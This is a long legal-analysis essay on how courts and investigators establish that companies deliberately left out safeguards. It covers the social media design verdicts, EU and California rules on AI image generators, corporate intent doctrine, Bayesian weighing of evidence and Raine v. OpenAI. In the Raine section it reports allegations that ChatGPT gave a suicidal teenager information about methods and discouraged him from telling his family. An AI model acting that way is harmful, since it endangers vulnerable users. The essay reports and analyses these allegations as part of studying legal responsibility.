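Two American juries applied rules of this kind to social media in March 2026. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M. sued Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube. She said she had used their apps compulsively since she was six and had developed anxiety and depression. According to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026), she blamed features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters.

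Her case was also partly about missing safeguards. Section 230, a federal statute, protects online services from many claims over what their users post. The Fashion Law's *Design on Trial* reports that in November 2025 Judge Carolyn Kuhl distinguished publishing content from features that the statute might not protect, including "the absence of meaningful parental controls". She let a jury decide whether the design had harmed K.G.M.

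The jurors did not have to decide whether Meta or YouTube wanted to harm children. On the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube, they found that the company was negligent in the app's "design or operation" and that it knew, or should reasonably have known, that the app was dangerous or likely to be dangerous to minors. They awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta and 30% from YouTube.

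State of mind came up only on a separate form for punitive damages. There the jurors answered "yes" to whether each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and they awarded another $3 million. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) describes this as a finding of malice, but the question joined the three with "or", so we can't tell from the answer which one the jurors had in mind. The answer also doesn't show that they thought anyone at the companies meant to hurt children.

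The day before, a jury in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangering children. Crowell & Moring report that this was the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or 75,000 violations. In a deception claim, a missing safeguard helps prove that the company's public statements were untrue, so it would help little against a company that had been open about what was missing. A judge later ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million to address harm to children's mental health, according to Amnesty International USA. Education Week (2026) reports that he also ordered safeguards, including hiding "like" counts by default on minors' accounts and stopping adults from messaging children they are not connected to.

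Internal records mattered in both trials. Armstrong Teasdale (2026), a law firm, calls Meta's documents and studies about young users "key pieces of evidence" on negligent design and failure to warn. In June Kuhl refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict. The Social Media Victims Law Center, in *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that Meta had shown "willful and conscious disregard" for the safety of minors. The centre represented K.G.M., but MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) also reports that Kuhl found ample evidence for the punitive award.

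It is much less clear that records of rejected safety features decided the verdict. A study showing that an app is harming teenagers proves that the company knew of a danger, and a memo in which an executive turns down a particular fix also proves that the company knew how to reduce it. The jurors' answers covered the design and operation of each app as a whole, so nobody can trace the verdict to one rejected feature. A juror quoted in The Standard's *He's the guru juror says Zuckerberg's testimony sealed Meta's fate* complained to reporters afterwards that Meta's chief executive had changed his testimony "back and forth".

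In the closest example, from New Mexico, Crowell & Moring report testimony that Meta encrypted chats by default despite internal warnings that this would make child predators harder to investigate. Encryption also protects users' privacy, so Meta could say that it had chosen one safeguard over another, which is a better excuse than leaving one out to save three weeks.

Meta appealed the Los Angeles verdict in July, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), so the verdict may not stand. *Woman Settles With Meta; She, Second Plaintiff Proceed to Trial vs. Snap* (2026) reports that Meta settled with another young woman in October, during jury selection, while her claim against Snap continued. Such settlements leave few verdicts that show what persuades juries.

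### Statutes that change the question

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The image company therefore could not blame its model alone. It could still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were at fault, so AB 316 does not make a missing filter proof of liability.

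A Rhode Island proposal goes further by having courts presume a mental state that the plaintiff would normally have to prove. The known facts don't show what the image company's managers were thinking, so whichever side has to prove their state of mind will probably lose. If the presumption covered the managers and they could rebut it, the company would need records showing why it left the filter off. If it covered the AI system instead, the court could apply rules that require intent without deciding anything about the managers, so readers could not infer what the managers intended from the word "intent" in the judgment.

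The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends the AI Act to prohibit certain systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, can break the ban by offering either a system intended to make such material or one for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and which lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

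Those phrases come from the regulation's recitals, which explain the binding articles. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) describes the same test in the amended Article 5 itself. The recitals' examples of suitable safeguards include refusal training, filters, abuse detection and limits on use. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood.

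If the image company launched in the EU with its filter off, it would probably break this rule whatever its managers intended. A 40% success rate makes the images both foreseeable and reproducible. The company would have to show that its other safeguards were adequate without the filter, which would be hard given that test result. Turning the filter on might not be enough. A system that still complied with 4% of such requests would be difficult to defend if rivals had brought their rates below 1%. The company would also have to act on reported misuse.

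Under the recitals, a system intended for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown. The seller of an undressing app therefore could not rely on a line in its terms of service saying that the people in the pictures had consented.

The EU applies a different test to deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else has supplied. They break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. The European politician Sergey Lagodinsky told Euronews (2026) that the focus is on providers because "we cannot enforce human behaviour here". EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the bans through the wrong procedure when the AI Act already had a process for reviewing its prohibitions. This complaint does not come from companies hoping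 to avoid the rule.

### The case for objective standards

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), argue that AI programs act on people's behalf without having intentions, so a company might escape a legal rule that requires intent by giving an employee's job to a program. They propose that courts either treat the program as if it intended the foreseeable results of its actions, or hold the people behind it to an objective standard of care. In copyright, for example, they would expect AI companies to take reasonable steps against infringement, such as filtering, and would give some protection to those that did.

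This argument works best when no person chose the harmful output. It is weaker for the decision to ship without a filter, because that decision was made by managers, who have intentions. A better reason to use an objective standard there is that it does not reward managers for staying ignorant. Under California's test for malice, a manager who read the test results is more likely to be found malicious than one who never ordered tests, whereas both can be liable for negligence.

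Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, suggest that courts examine an AI system for evidence of human fault. Courts would use its safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care, its predictive processing for foresight, and its "goal-directedness" for intent. The aim is to trace responsibility back to the developers, businesses and users whose choices shaped what the system did, without making AI systems legal persons.

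Safety architecture is the most useful of these for judging a missing safeguard, because a court can check without reading the developer's emails whether a filter exists, whether it was on, and how much it would have blocked. The proxy for intent is less reliable. An image generator that makes the picture a user asked for is pursuing the user's goal, and it behaves the same way whether the managers wanted such requests or dreaded them.

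### The case for keeping intent

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". People blame a company more for leaving out a safeguard because it wanted sexual images of real people than for leaving it out because it was in a hurry. Under the principle of fair labelling, the verdicts should differ too.

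Requiring proof of fault also protects the accused. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap collector had taken spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, thinking that nobody wanted them. The trial judge would not let the jury consider whether the collector believed this, and the jury convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because stealing requires a guilty mind. That reasoning is strongest for crimes and much weaker when a court orders a company to compensate the person in the picture, since somebody has to bear the loss and she did nothing to cause it.

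Objective standards can also fail to give fair warning. People usually know whether they are trying to hurt someone, but a developer may not know what a jury will later call reasonable. Choi acknowledges that long efforts to define reasonable software development have not succeeded, and suggests that it may be fairer for now to judge AI developers by the customs of their field. The EU's test raises a similar problem because the state of the art keeps changing, so a filter that is adequate at launch may be inadequate a year later. The image company could hardly claim that it lacked fair warning, because it knew about the risk and had a working remedy.

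Punishment should also be in proportion to fault. A provider that breaks the EU ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although smaller companies have a lower ceiling. An authority can find a breach without deciding what the managers wanted, but the AI Act requires it to consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when it sets the fine. The image company could expect a larger fine if its managers had hoped the images would attract subscribers than if they had never opened the test results.

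## Establishing that a safeguard was left out on purpose

A fine, a punitive award or a damning headline may depend on whether a company left a safeguard out on purpose. An investigator can find out by asking five questions in order. An early "no" can end the inquiry, because a company can't have deliberately left out a filter that was impossible to build.

### The five questions

The investigator first asks whether a workable safeguard existed at the time. The best sources are the developer's own prototypes and test results, followed by rivals' products and published research. The main danger is hindsight, because a filter that is routine today may have been a research project when the company launched. Test results can also mislead, since engineers choose the prompts. The image company's filter lets 4% of the test requests through, but real users may word their requests in ways nobody tested.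 If a rival's product does much less, its safeguard is weak evidence that a similar one would have worked for the developer.

If a safeguard existed, the next question is whether the developer knew about both the risk and the safeguard. A manager who knows that the generator makes sexual images of real people but has never heard of the filter has not decided to leave it out. Test reports, user complaints, staff messages and testimony can all show knowledge. But a report in a shared folder or an automatically written log is evidence of knowledge only if somebody read it. Former employees who testify may have seen only part of the company, or may hold a grudge. A public admission shows what the company knew when it made the admission, which may be long after the launch.

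The investigator then looks for a decision and the person who made it. A safeguard can be missing without anyone having decided to omit it, for instance if two teams each assume that the other is building the filter. Launch approvals, minutes, task lists and the code's history can show who turned a setting off and when. An executive's signature on a launch form doesn't prove that the executive knew the filter was missing, because the form may not have mentioned it. If there is no record, it may mean that nobody made a decision or that someone chose not to write it down.

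The fourth question is what changed between versions. This is often the most revealing, because removing a safeguard takes an action that somebody can usually trace. Evidence can come from old code, saved settings, archived web pages and successive editions of a company's rules. But a company can change its rules without changing its software, or the reverse. It can also move a rule to a different heading without weakening it. Harm that rises after a change might have risen anyway.

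Finally, the investigator asks whether the developer used the same technique against other risks. Suppose the image company left one filter off but switched on another, built the same way, to block cartoon characters owned by film studios. The company could no longer claim that its engineers couldn't make filtering work or that it objected to filters on principle. The investigator can look for evidence of such selective protection in product settings, test reports and the company's statements in other lawsuits.

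When a company guards against some harms but not others, its choice is good evidence of what it could do and what it put first, but weak evidence that it wanted the harms it didn't guard against. An image company that blocks cartoon characters but not real people might protect the characters just because studios sue. The comparison also fails if one risk is much harder to detect than the other. A cartoon character looks much the same in every picture, but a filter for real people has to tell a stranger's face from an invented one.

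### Whose mind counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so a court has to attribute somebody's state of mind to it. American federal criminal law does this readily. Since *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a company has been liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The employee can be quite junior. If one product manager at the image company left the filter off to attract people who wanted sexual images, a court could treat that purpose as the company's. (California is stricter about punitive damages, which require fault by someone senior.)

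Purpose is harder to establish when no single employee knew enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. The bank was legally required to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew between them, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both. The federal appeals court in Boston approved this "collective knowledge" instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among their staff as they divide the work.

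The doctrine could matter a great deal to an AI developer. At the image company, an engineer might know the 40% figure, an analyst might know that thousands of users are likely to ask for sexual images of real people, and an executive might know that the filter is off. None of them knows that the launch will produce thousands of these images, but the doctrine would attribute that knowledge to the company.

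Critics object that the collective-knowledge doctrine can make a company guilty when none of its employees is. Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that *Bank of New England* was a case of wilful blindness and gives the doctrine little support. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected a collective-knowledge instruction in a civil fraud case. It did not want a jury to combine facts known to different employees and conclude that the company knew its claims were false when none of those employees did.

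Even where courts accept the doctrine, it cannot establish purpose. An engineer's test result and an analyst's forecast can together show that the image company knew the images were coming, but not that it wanted them. Anyone who claims that it did must still find a person there who wanted them. In *Bank of New England*, pooled knowledge was not enough because the crime had to be wilful, so the judge told the jury to look for an employee who acted wilfully or for "flagrant organizational indifference" to the reporting duty.

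English law has traditionally taken a much narrower view of whose state of mind counts as a company's. In *Tesco Supermarkets v. Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that only the people who act as a company's "directing mind and will" count as the company, and that a shop manager did not. This rule made it hard to convict large companies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were shut. Managers ashore had refused, and one had asked whether the captains also needed an indicator to tell them that the storekeeper was awake and sober. The manslaughter prosecution of the ferry company collapsed because the evidence did not show that anyone senior enough to count as the company had been reckless.

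Parliament has since loosened the rule. In 2007 it created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter, which depends on how senior managers organised the company's activities. A 2023 Act made companies liable for economic crimes that senior managers commit within their authority, and the government has moved to extend this to other crimes. The image company's chief executive would count under any of these rules, but a product manager might not.

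### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The family's *First Amended Complaint*, filed by Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods, discouraged him from letting his family see his distress, and offered to help him write a note. No court has tested these allegations at trial. In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

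In October 2025, the Raines amended their complaint to accuse OpenAI of intentional misconduct rather than reckless indifference. They mainly allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard on purpose, not that it intended Adam's death. In their request for punitive damages, they still accuse OpenAI of "conscious disregard" for young users' safety, which is closer to recklessness. Their main claims, which *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes as familiar tort doctrines, don't require intent, although another claim is based on a criminal statute on deliberately helping someone commit suicide.

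The Raines argue that OpenAI already had a workable safeguard in its moderation software, which scores messages for harmful content. They allege that the software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and argue that OpenAI could have used those scores to end the conversations, alert his parents or send him to human help. They also allege that the software gave a self-harm score of 0% to the last photograph he uploaded, which they regard as an unmistakable warning. This suggests that the software was unreliable with images, but if the other figures are right, OpenAI had hundreds of chances to act on the text alone.

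OpenAI's computers recorded the flags, but the Raines would still have to show that a person there knew about them or about the general problem. To show knowledge of the general problem, they rely partly on two test scores for GPT-4o, the model Adam used. It scored 100% on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in tests with several rounds of conversation. The Raines infer that OpenAI had tested the model almost entirely on isolated questions, even though it had built the product for long conversations.

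Some of the gap between the two scores may come from harder questions rather than longer conversations. In the system card for GPT-5, a later model, OpenAI describes the second test as "more challenging" and says that its recent models score close to perfectly on the first. OpenAI also cautions that the error rates in these tests do not represent average use, so the 73.5% score does not mean that GPT-4o gave harmful answers in a quarter of real conversations about self-harm. GPT-5 scored 80.5% in the same category in August 2025 and 89.0% after an October update.

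The dates are a bigger problem for the Raines. OpenAI published both scores in August 2025, four months after Adam died, so the scores don't show what anyone at the company knew when GPT-4o launched in May 2024. Results from tests of long conversations that OpenAI ran before the launch would be much stronger evidence. If it ran no such tests, that may have been negligent, but it would not by itself be wilful blindness. OpenAI later introduced tests that simulate multi-turn conversations about self-harm, before launching GPT-5.3 Instant.

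The Raines also rely on OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, a post published on the day they sued. In it OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer, and that it had learned this "over time", but it didn't say when. The Raines allege that OpenAI either discovered the problem in testing before the launch, which would mean it launched a product it knew to be faulty, or learned of it in the following months, which would mean it kept selling the product after discovering the fault.

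The Raines allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by a day, that this squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week, and that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time. If they can prove this, they will have shown that the head of the company decided to shorten testing, but not that he changed the rules on self-harm. They say only in general terms that Altman directed OpenAI's safety policies, and they blame unnamed employees for giving suicide prevention a lower priority. They have not yet identified who changed the self-harm rules or what that person expected to happen.

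The accusation of intentional misconduct depends mostly on what changed between three editions of OpenAI's rules for how ChatGPT should behave. The first is a set of guidelines dated July 2022. The Raines reproduce one page of them in their complaint, and Fortune (2023) reported that under them ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for inappropriate content. The second is OpenAI's *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), the first draft of the document now known as the Model Spec. The third is the February 2025 revision, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

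| Edition | What the Raines allege | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. | ChatGPT should refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dropped the refusal rule and told ChatGPT to keep talking. | ChatGPT must not "encourage or enable self-harm", and a sample answer refuses to describe methods. In discussions of mental health it should not "change or quit the conversation". |
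| February 2025 | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and merely urged caution. | The ban and the sample refusal remain, under a heading about risky situations. ChatGPT should "never" change or quit a mental health conversation. |

The Raines overstate the change. The 2022 rule covered requests for certain content, and it isn't clear that it applied to a user who only said he felt suicidal. When they quote the 2024 guidance on staying in the conversation, they stop just before a sentence that refers readers to the ban on enabling self-harm. Elsewhere they mention the ban and acknowledge that the rules told ChatGPT to refuse self-harm requests, but argue that other instructions got in the way. They also give inconsistent dates for the removal of the refusal rule, May 2024 in some passages and February 2025 in another.

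The Raines also misdate one of the alleged conflicts. They blame the hurried 2024 launch for rules that stopped ChatGPT from asking users what they intended, but that restriction appears in the 2025 edition, in a rule about illicit behaviour. In 2024 OpenAI told the assistant to ask a clarifying question when a request was very unclear.

The Raines are right that the rules changed. The instruction not to quit the conversation appears in 2024 and becomes slightly firmer in 2025. The 2024 edition placed self-harm beside the rule against helping with weapons. The following year, OpenAI put weapons under "disallowed content" and self-harm under "risky situations". OpenAI must have made these edits deliberately, but they don't show that it decided to let ChatGPT help anyone commit suicide, because every edition prohibited that in some form. The 2025 edition also ranks the ban on enabling self-harm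 above the instruction not to quit, since the ban is a platform-level rule that users cannot override.

It is also unclear how far the edits changed ChatGPT. The early guidelines were instructions for people, although the Raines write as if OpenAI had reprogrammed the model. OpenAI explained in *How should AI systems behave* that human reviewers used the guidelines to rate possible answers, and that the model then generalised from the ratings. *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) likewise describes models as learning from data instead of following an explicit program. When OpenAI published the 2024 Model Spec, it said that it had "not yet used" the document in that form, although parts came from material it had used in training. A model may also break its developer's rules, which is why researchers run checks like the one in *SpecEval* (2025).

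If ChatGPT gave Adam the information his parents describe, it broke the rules in force at the time, which looks more like a safeguard failing than OpenAI removing one. OpenAI could still be reckless if it knew about the failures and left the product unchanged, and the Raines can argue that telling ChatGPT never to leave the conversation made failure more likely. The instructions and examples that OpenAI gave its trainers before and after May 2024 would help settle whether it removed a safeguard. Adam's use of ChatGPT would not settle this. The Raines allege that it rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 in April, after the second rule change, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway.

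**Did OpenAI protect against other risks in the same way?** The Raines say that ChatGPT flatly refused requests for copyrighted material, while OpenAI told it only to "try" to prevent harm to suicidal users. But in the 2025 edition, OpenAI ranked the rules on copyright and self-harm equally high and illustrated each with a refusal. The word "try" comes from a neighbouring rule about imminent dangers such as gas leaks. If anything, the copyright rule is worded more softly, since OpenAI asks ChatGPT to respect creators' rights "while striving to be helpful".

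The product's behaviour is a better basis for comparison than the wording of its rules. The Raines allege that OpenAI had the technology to stop a conversation and used it for copyright, but in their examples ChatGPT only declines a request. It won't supply the full text of a book, for instance, and after refusing to make a picture of a public figure, it offers to help with something else. These examples show that OpenAI could train a model to refuse, but not that it ended conversations over copyright. The Raines' case would be much stronger if ChatGPT kept refusing to print song lyrics after hundreds of messages but gave way on suicide. That would suggest that OpenAI had worked harder to protect publishers than users like Adam.

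### Staying in the conversation

OpenAI also has a reason to treat the two subjects differently. Someone who can't get a song's lyrics loses very little, but a suicidal person who gets a flat refusal may feel rejected and stop looking for help. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* said that ChatGPT can offer people a "supportive space" and guide them towards friends, family or a professional. The company's 2025 rules list changing the subject as an example of a bad reply to someone who says they might kill themselves.

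Some clinical evidence supports talking openly about suicide. Dazzi and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in 2014 and found that asking people about suicide did not significantly increase suicidal thoughts. But those studies examined questions from researchers and clinicians, not months of conversation with a chatbot. According to Edelson PC, a group of clinicians wrote an open letter in September 2025 recommending that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, then directing the person to someone they trust or to a crisis line. This differs from both the bare refusal of 2022 and a chatbot that continues the conversation indefinitely.

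The clinical argument could innocently explain why OpenAI told ChatGPT not to quit the conversation, but it doesn't excuse giving a suicidal person information about methods. A chatbot can refuse to give that information and still keep talking to the person. OpenAI has since described training ChatGPT to do roughly this, by recognising signs of danger that build up over a conversation, refusing the harmful request and guiding the user towards support. The argument also doesn't show why OpenAI changed its rules in 2024. The company said in August 2025 that it was working with more than 90 physicians, but the Raines could fairly ask whether any of them had advised on the earlier change.

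### Where the case stands

The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the Raines' suit among others. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), Judge Stephen M. Murphy agreed in February to coordinate 12 cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced delusions as well as suicidal thoughts.

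The number of coordinated suits had reached 33 by 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reported the same day that the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. In October, eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against the company. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that these suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so the same accusation in eight complaints should not count as eight independent pieces of evidence.

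## Weighing the omission against innocent explanations

An investigator may be able to show that a developer knew about a danger, had a safeguard that worked and decided to ship without it. An accuser usually wants to go further and say what the developer meant by this. Set out in steps, the argument goes:

1. The developer knew of the risk.
2. It could have reduced the risk.
3. It chose not to.
4. So it wanted the harm, or at least accepted it.

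A developer can dispute any of the first three steps. It will probably say that the safeguard would have cost too much, blocked lawful requests or invaded users' privacy, that something else already did the same job, that everyone was in a hurry, or that nobody thought the risk was serious. The fourth step has a different weakness, because its "or" joins two very different accusations. An accuser who has shown only that a company accepted the harm can easily leave readers thinking that it wanted the harm.

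### Testing the premises

The image company knew that its system complied with 40% of test prompts for sexual images of real people. But the risk also depends on how many users will ask for such images, and managers can honestly disagree about that. One may expect thousands of requests, while another expects a handful because the company is selling mainly to architects. An honest underestimate usually leaves evidence, because managers who made one would be surprised by the first complaints and would probably change course. If they had hired extra staff before the launch to handle complaints about sexual images, they could hardly say they had expected none.

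Managers may also have known about the risk but relied on another safeguard. The strength of that explanation depends on what the engineers measured. If they had trained the model to refuse such requests, the 40% figure already includes that training's failures, so the company can't cite the training as a reason not to worry. A policy of closing abusers' accounts is a better answer, because the test didn't measure its effect. It might stop abusers from making more images, but it wouldn't protect the person shown in the first one.

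The second premise is nearly always true, since any company can reduce a risk to zero by not launching. It is more useful to ask what the company would have had to give up to reduce the risk. For the image company, one drawback was a three-week delay. But if the managers were only trying to avoid that delay, the engineers could have finished the work after the launch and turned the filter on in the fourth week. Saving time doesn't explain why a filter would still be off six months later.

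The filter wrongly blocks 3% of lawful requests, a lasting drawback that may fall mostly on people with good reasons for asking, such as artists and medical illustrators. An investigator can check how seriously the company took this drawback by finding out whether its engineers tried a looser setting that blocked fewer lawful requests. If the company switched on another filter, for cartoon characters, that wrongly blocked 5% of requests, then the 3% error rate was probably not why it left this one out.

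Privacy is a strong objection to some safeguards. A filter has to read what people type, which is intrusive in a private messaging service or on a user's own computer. The objection is much weaker when a company's servers already receive every request.

Haste mainly weakens the third premise. A rushed team may drop everything unfinished in a single meeting without discussing what each item was for. In that case, the company chose to launch without specifically deciding to leave out the filter. Haste is a convincing explanation if the team also dropped features that would have made money, but less so if it found time to build a new payment page.

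Most of these replies are stronger evidence that the company did not want the images than that it did not accept the risk of them. Managers who read the 40% figure and launched early to save three weeks accepted a risk, even if they were busy. Honest disagreement and reliance on another safeguard are exceptions, because managers who sincerely thought the risk was tiny may have accepted little or none of it.

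### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayes' rule is a formula for changing one's mind in proportion to the evidence. It starts from a prior probability for each explanation, meaning how likely the explanation was before the evidence came in. Each prior is multiplied by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and each product is then divided by the total of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%:

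P(explanation | evidence) = P(explanation) × P(evidence | explanation) ÷ P(evidence)

Suppose that before learning about the filter, an investigator gives a 2% chance that the image company wanted the abuse, a 28% chance that it knew of the risk and accepted it, and a 70% chance that it did not appreciate the risk. The investigator thinks a company that wanted the abuse would almost certainly ship with the filter off, and puts the chance at 90%. A company that accepted the risk might go either way, so the investigator gives it a 50% chance. A company that did not appreciate the risk gets only a 10% chance, assuming its managers would usually switch on whatever their engineers had built.

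| Explanation | Prior | Chance of shipping with the filter off | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted the abuse | 2% | 0.9 | 0.018 | 8% |
| Knew and accepted the risk | 28% | 0.5 | 0.140 | 61% |
| Did not appreciate the risk | 70% | 0.1 | 0.070 | 31% |

The missing filter quadruples the investigator's probability that the company wanted the abuse, but only to 8%. The bigger change is that the investigator now thinks the company probably accepted the risk. A company that wanted the abuse is nine times as likely to ship with the filter off as one that did not appreciate the risk (0.9 ÷ 0.1), but only 1.8 times as likely as one that accepted it (0.9 ÷ 0.5). The omission is therefore decent evidence that the company appreciated the risk, but poor evidence that it wanted the abuse rather than just accepted the risk.

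Now suppose the investigator finds an advertisement in which the company promoted sexual images of real people. A company that wanted the abuse might well run one, but it might also be afraid to, so the chance is 0.5. The chance is 0.05 for a company that accepted the risk and 0.01 for one that did not appreciate it. Applying the rule again to the results in the table gives about 54% for wanting the abuse, 42% for accepting the risk and 4% for not appreciating it.

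The advertisement is stronger evidence than the missing filter because a company that wanted the abuse is ten times as likely to run it as one that put up with the abuse. On its own, the advertisement would have raised the probability that the company wanted the abuse only to 32%. Together with the missing filter, it raises that probability to 54%, which is still far too low for a criminal jury. The Supreme Court used the missing filters in *Grokster* in roughly this way, to strengthen other evidence of intent.

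None of the figures comes from data, so the next table shows how the result changes with the prior probability that the company wanted the abuse. The other two explanations stay in the same proportion to each other.

| Prior probability of wanting the abuse | After the missing filter | After the advertisement as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% | 10% |
| 2% | 8% | 54% |
| 10% | 32% | 86% |

Two people who agree about all the evidence can therefore reach very different verdicts. An investigator would have to start out thinking there was about a 19% chance that the company wanted the abuse to conclude from the missing filter alone that it probably did. That would be a harsh starting view of an ordinary image company, but not of someone selling an app that undresses people.

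The chances of shipping with the filter off matter too, and the 0.1 is the least certain of them. Managers who see no danger might also see no reason to wait three weeks. If their chance of leaving the filter off is 0.5 instead, the investigator learns very little from the missing filter. The probability that they did not appreciate the risk falls only from 70% to 69%, and the probability that they wanted the abuse is under 4%.

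Investigators also risk counting the same evidence twice. An investigator can apply the rule to one piece of evidence at a time only if the pieces are independent under each explanation. Suppose the investigator reads about the advertisement in a newspaper, finds it again in a complaint, and treats it as two advertisements. The probability that the company wanted the abuse then rises from 54% to 93%, although there is no new evidence.

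A shared cause behind two different facts is harder to notice. A rushed launch might explain both the missing filter and an outside agency's advertisement that nobody at the company checked. The advertisement would then be less surprising from a company that merely accepted the risk. If the chance of such a company running it is 0.2 instead of 0.05, the probability that the company wanted the abuse falls from 54% to about 24%.

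### What would have happened otherwise

An investigator can also try to distinguish wanting the images from accepting them by asking whether the managers would still have left the filter off if it had caused no delay, blocked no lawful requests and had no other drawbacks. If they would have turned it on, avoiding those drawbacks was at least a necessary part of their reason for leaving it off. If they would still have left it off, they had some other reason. Wanting the images is an obvious candidate, but so is laziness, since people often fail to make improvements that have no drawbacks.

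The same question shows why omitting a cheap safeguard is stronger evidence than omitting an expensive one. If the filter had been free, the chance of leaving it off might fall to 0.05 for a company that accepted the risk and to 0.02 for one that did not appreciate it. With the original priors, the missing filter alone would then put the probability that the company wanted the abuse at 39% instead of 8%.

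We can also ask whether the managers would have counted their plan as a failure if no sexual images had followed. The philosopher R. A. Duff defends this "test of failure" in the chapter "Intention in Action" of *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990). Under this test, people intend the effects their action needs to succeed, and any other effects they foresee are side effects.

Under the test of failure, people can welcome a side effect without intending it. Duff imagines a teacher who gives a student's essay the fail grade it deserves and is glad that the grade will hurt her, because she has annoyed him all term. If she turned out not to mind, the grade would still be fair and he would not think he had failed, so he did not intend to hurt her. Similarly, managers at the image company might be pleased that sexual images were bringing in subscribers without having left the filter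 off for that reason. A manager's email celebrating those subscribers after the launch is therefore weaker evidence of intent than a forecast that relied on them beforehand.

One objection is that a plan can succeed without the means the planner chose. Duff gives the example of a man who writes a begging letter pretending to be a poor widow. The recipient sees through the lie but sends money anyway. The man gets what he wanted, yet he plainly intended to deceive the recipient. Duff answers that the test depends on what the person believed when he acted, and the man believed he would get no money unless the lie worked. So if the image company's managers believed that only sexual images would attract enough subscribers, they intended the images, even if the product later sold well to architects.

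Both questions are about hypothetical situations, so the managers' own answers are weak evidence after a scandal. An investigator can learn more from a similar situation that actually occurred. For example, if a software update later made the filter free to run, did the company turn it on? When complaints led to a drop in sexual images, did the managers report the drop to the board as good news or as lost revenue?

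### Formal definitions of intention

Researchers have tried to state ideas like these precisely enough to apply them to software. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that people intend an outcome if they would not have acted had their action made no difference to it. To check this, an analyst supposes that the action's outcome will happen whatever the person does, and asks whether the person would still prefer the same action.

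Suppose an early launch is worth $900,000 to the image company's managers and the sexual images are worth nothing to them. They would leave the filter off to gain the $900,000 even if the same number of images would appear whatever they did, so they did not intend the images. Now suppose an early launch is worth nothing, but the images will bring in $2 million in subscriptions. If the images and subscriptions would come anyway, the managers would have no reason to leave the filter off, so they did intend the images.

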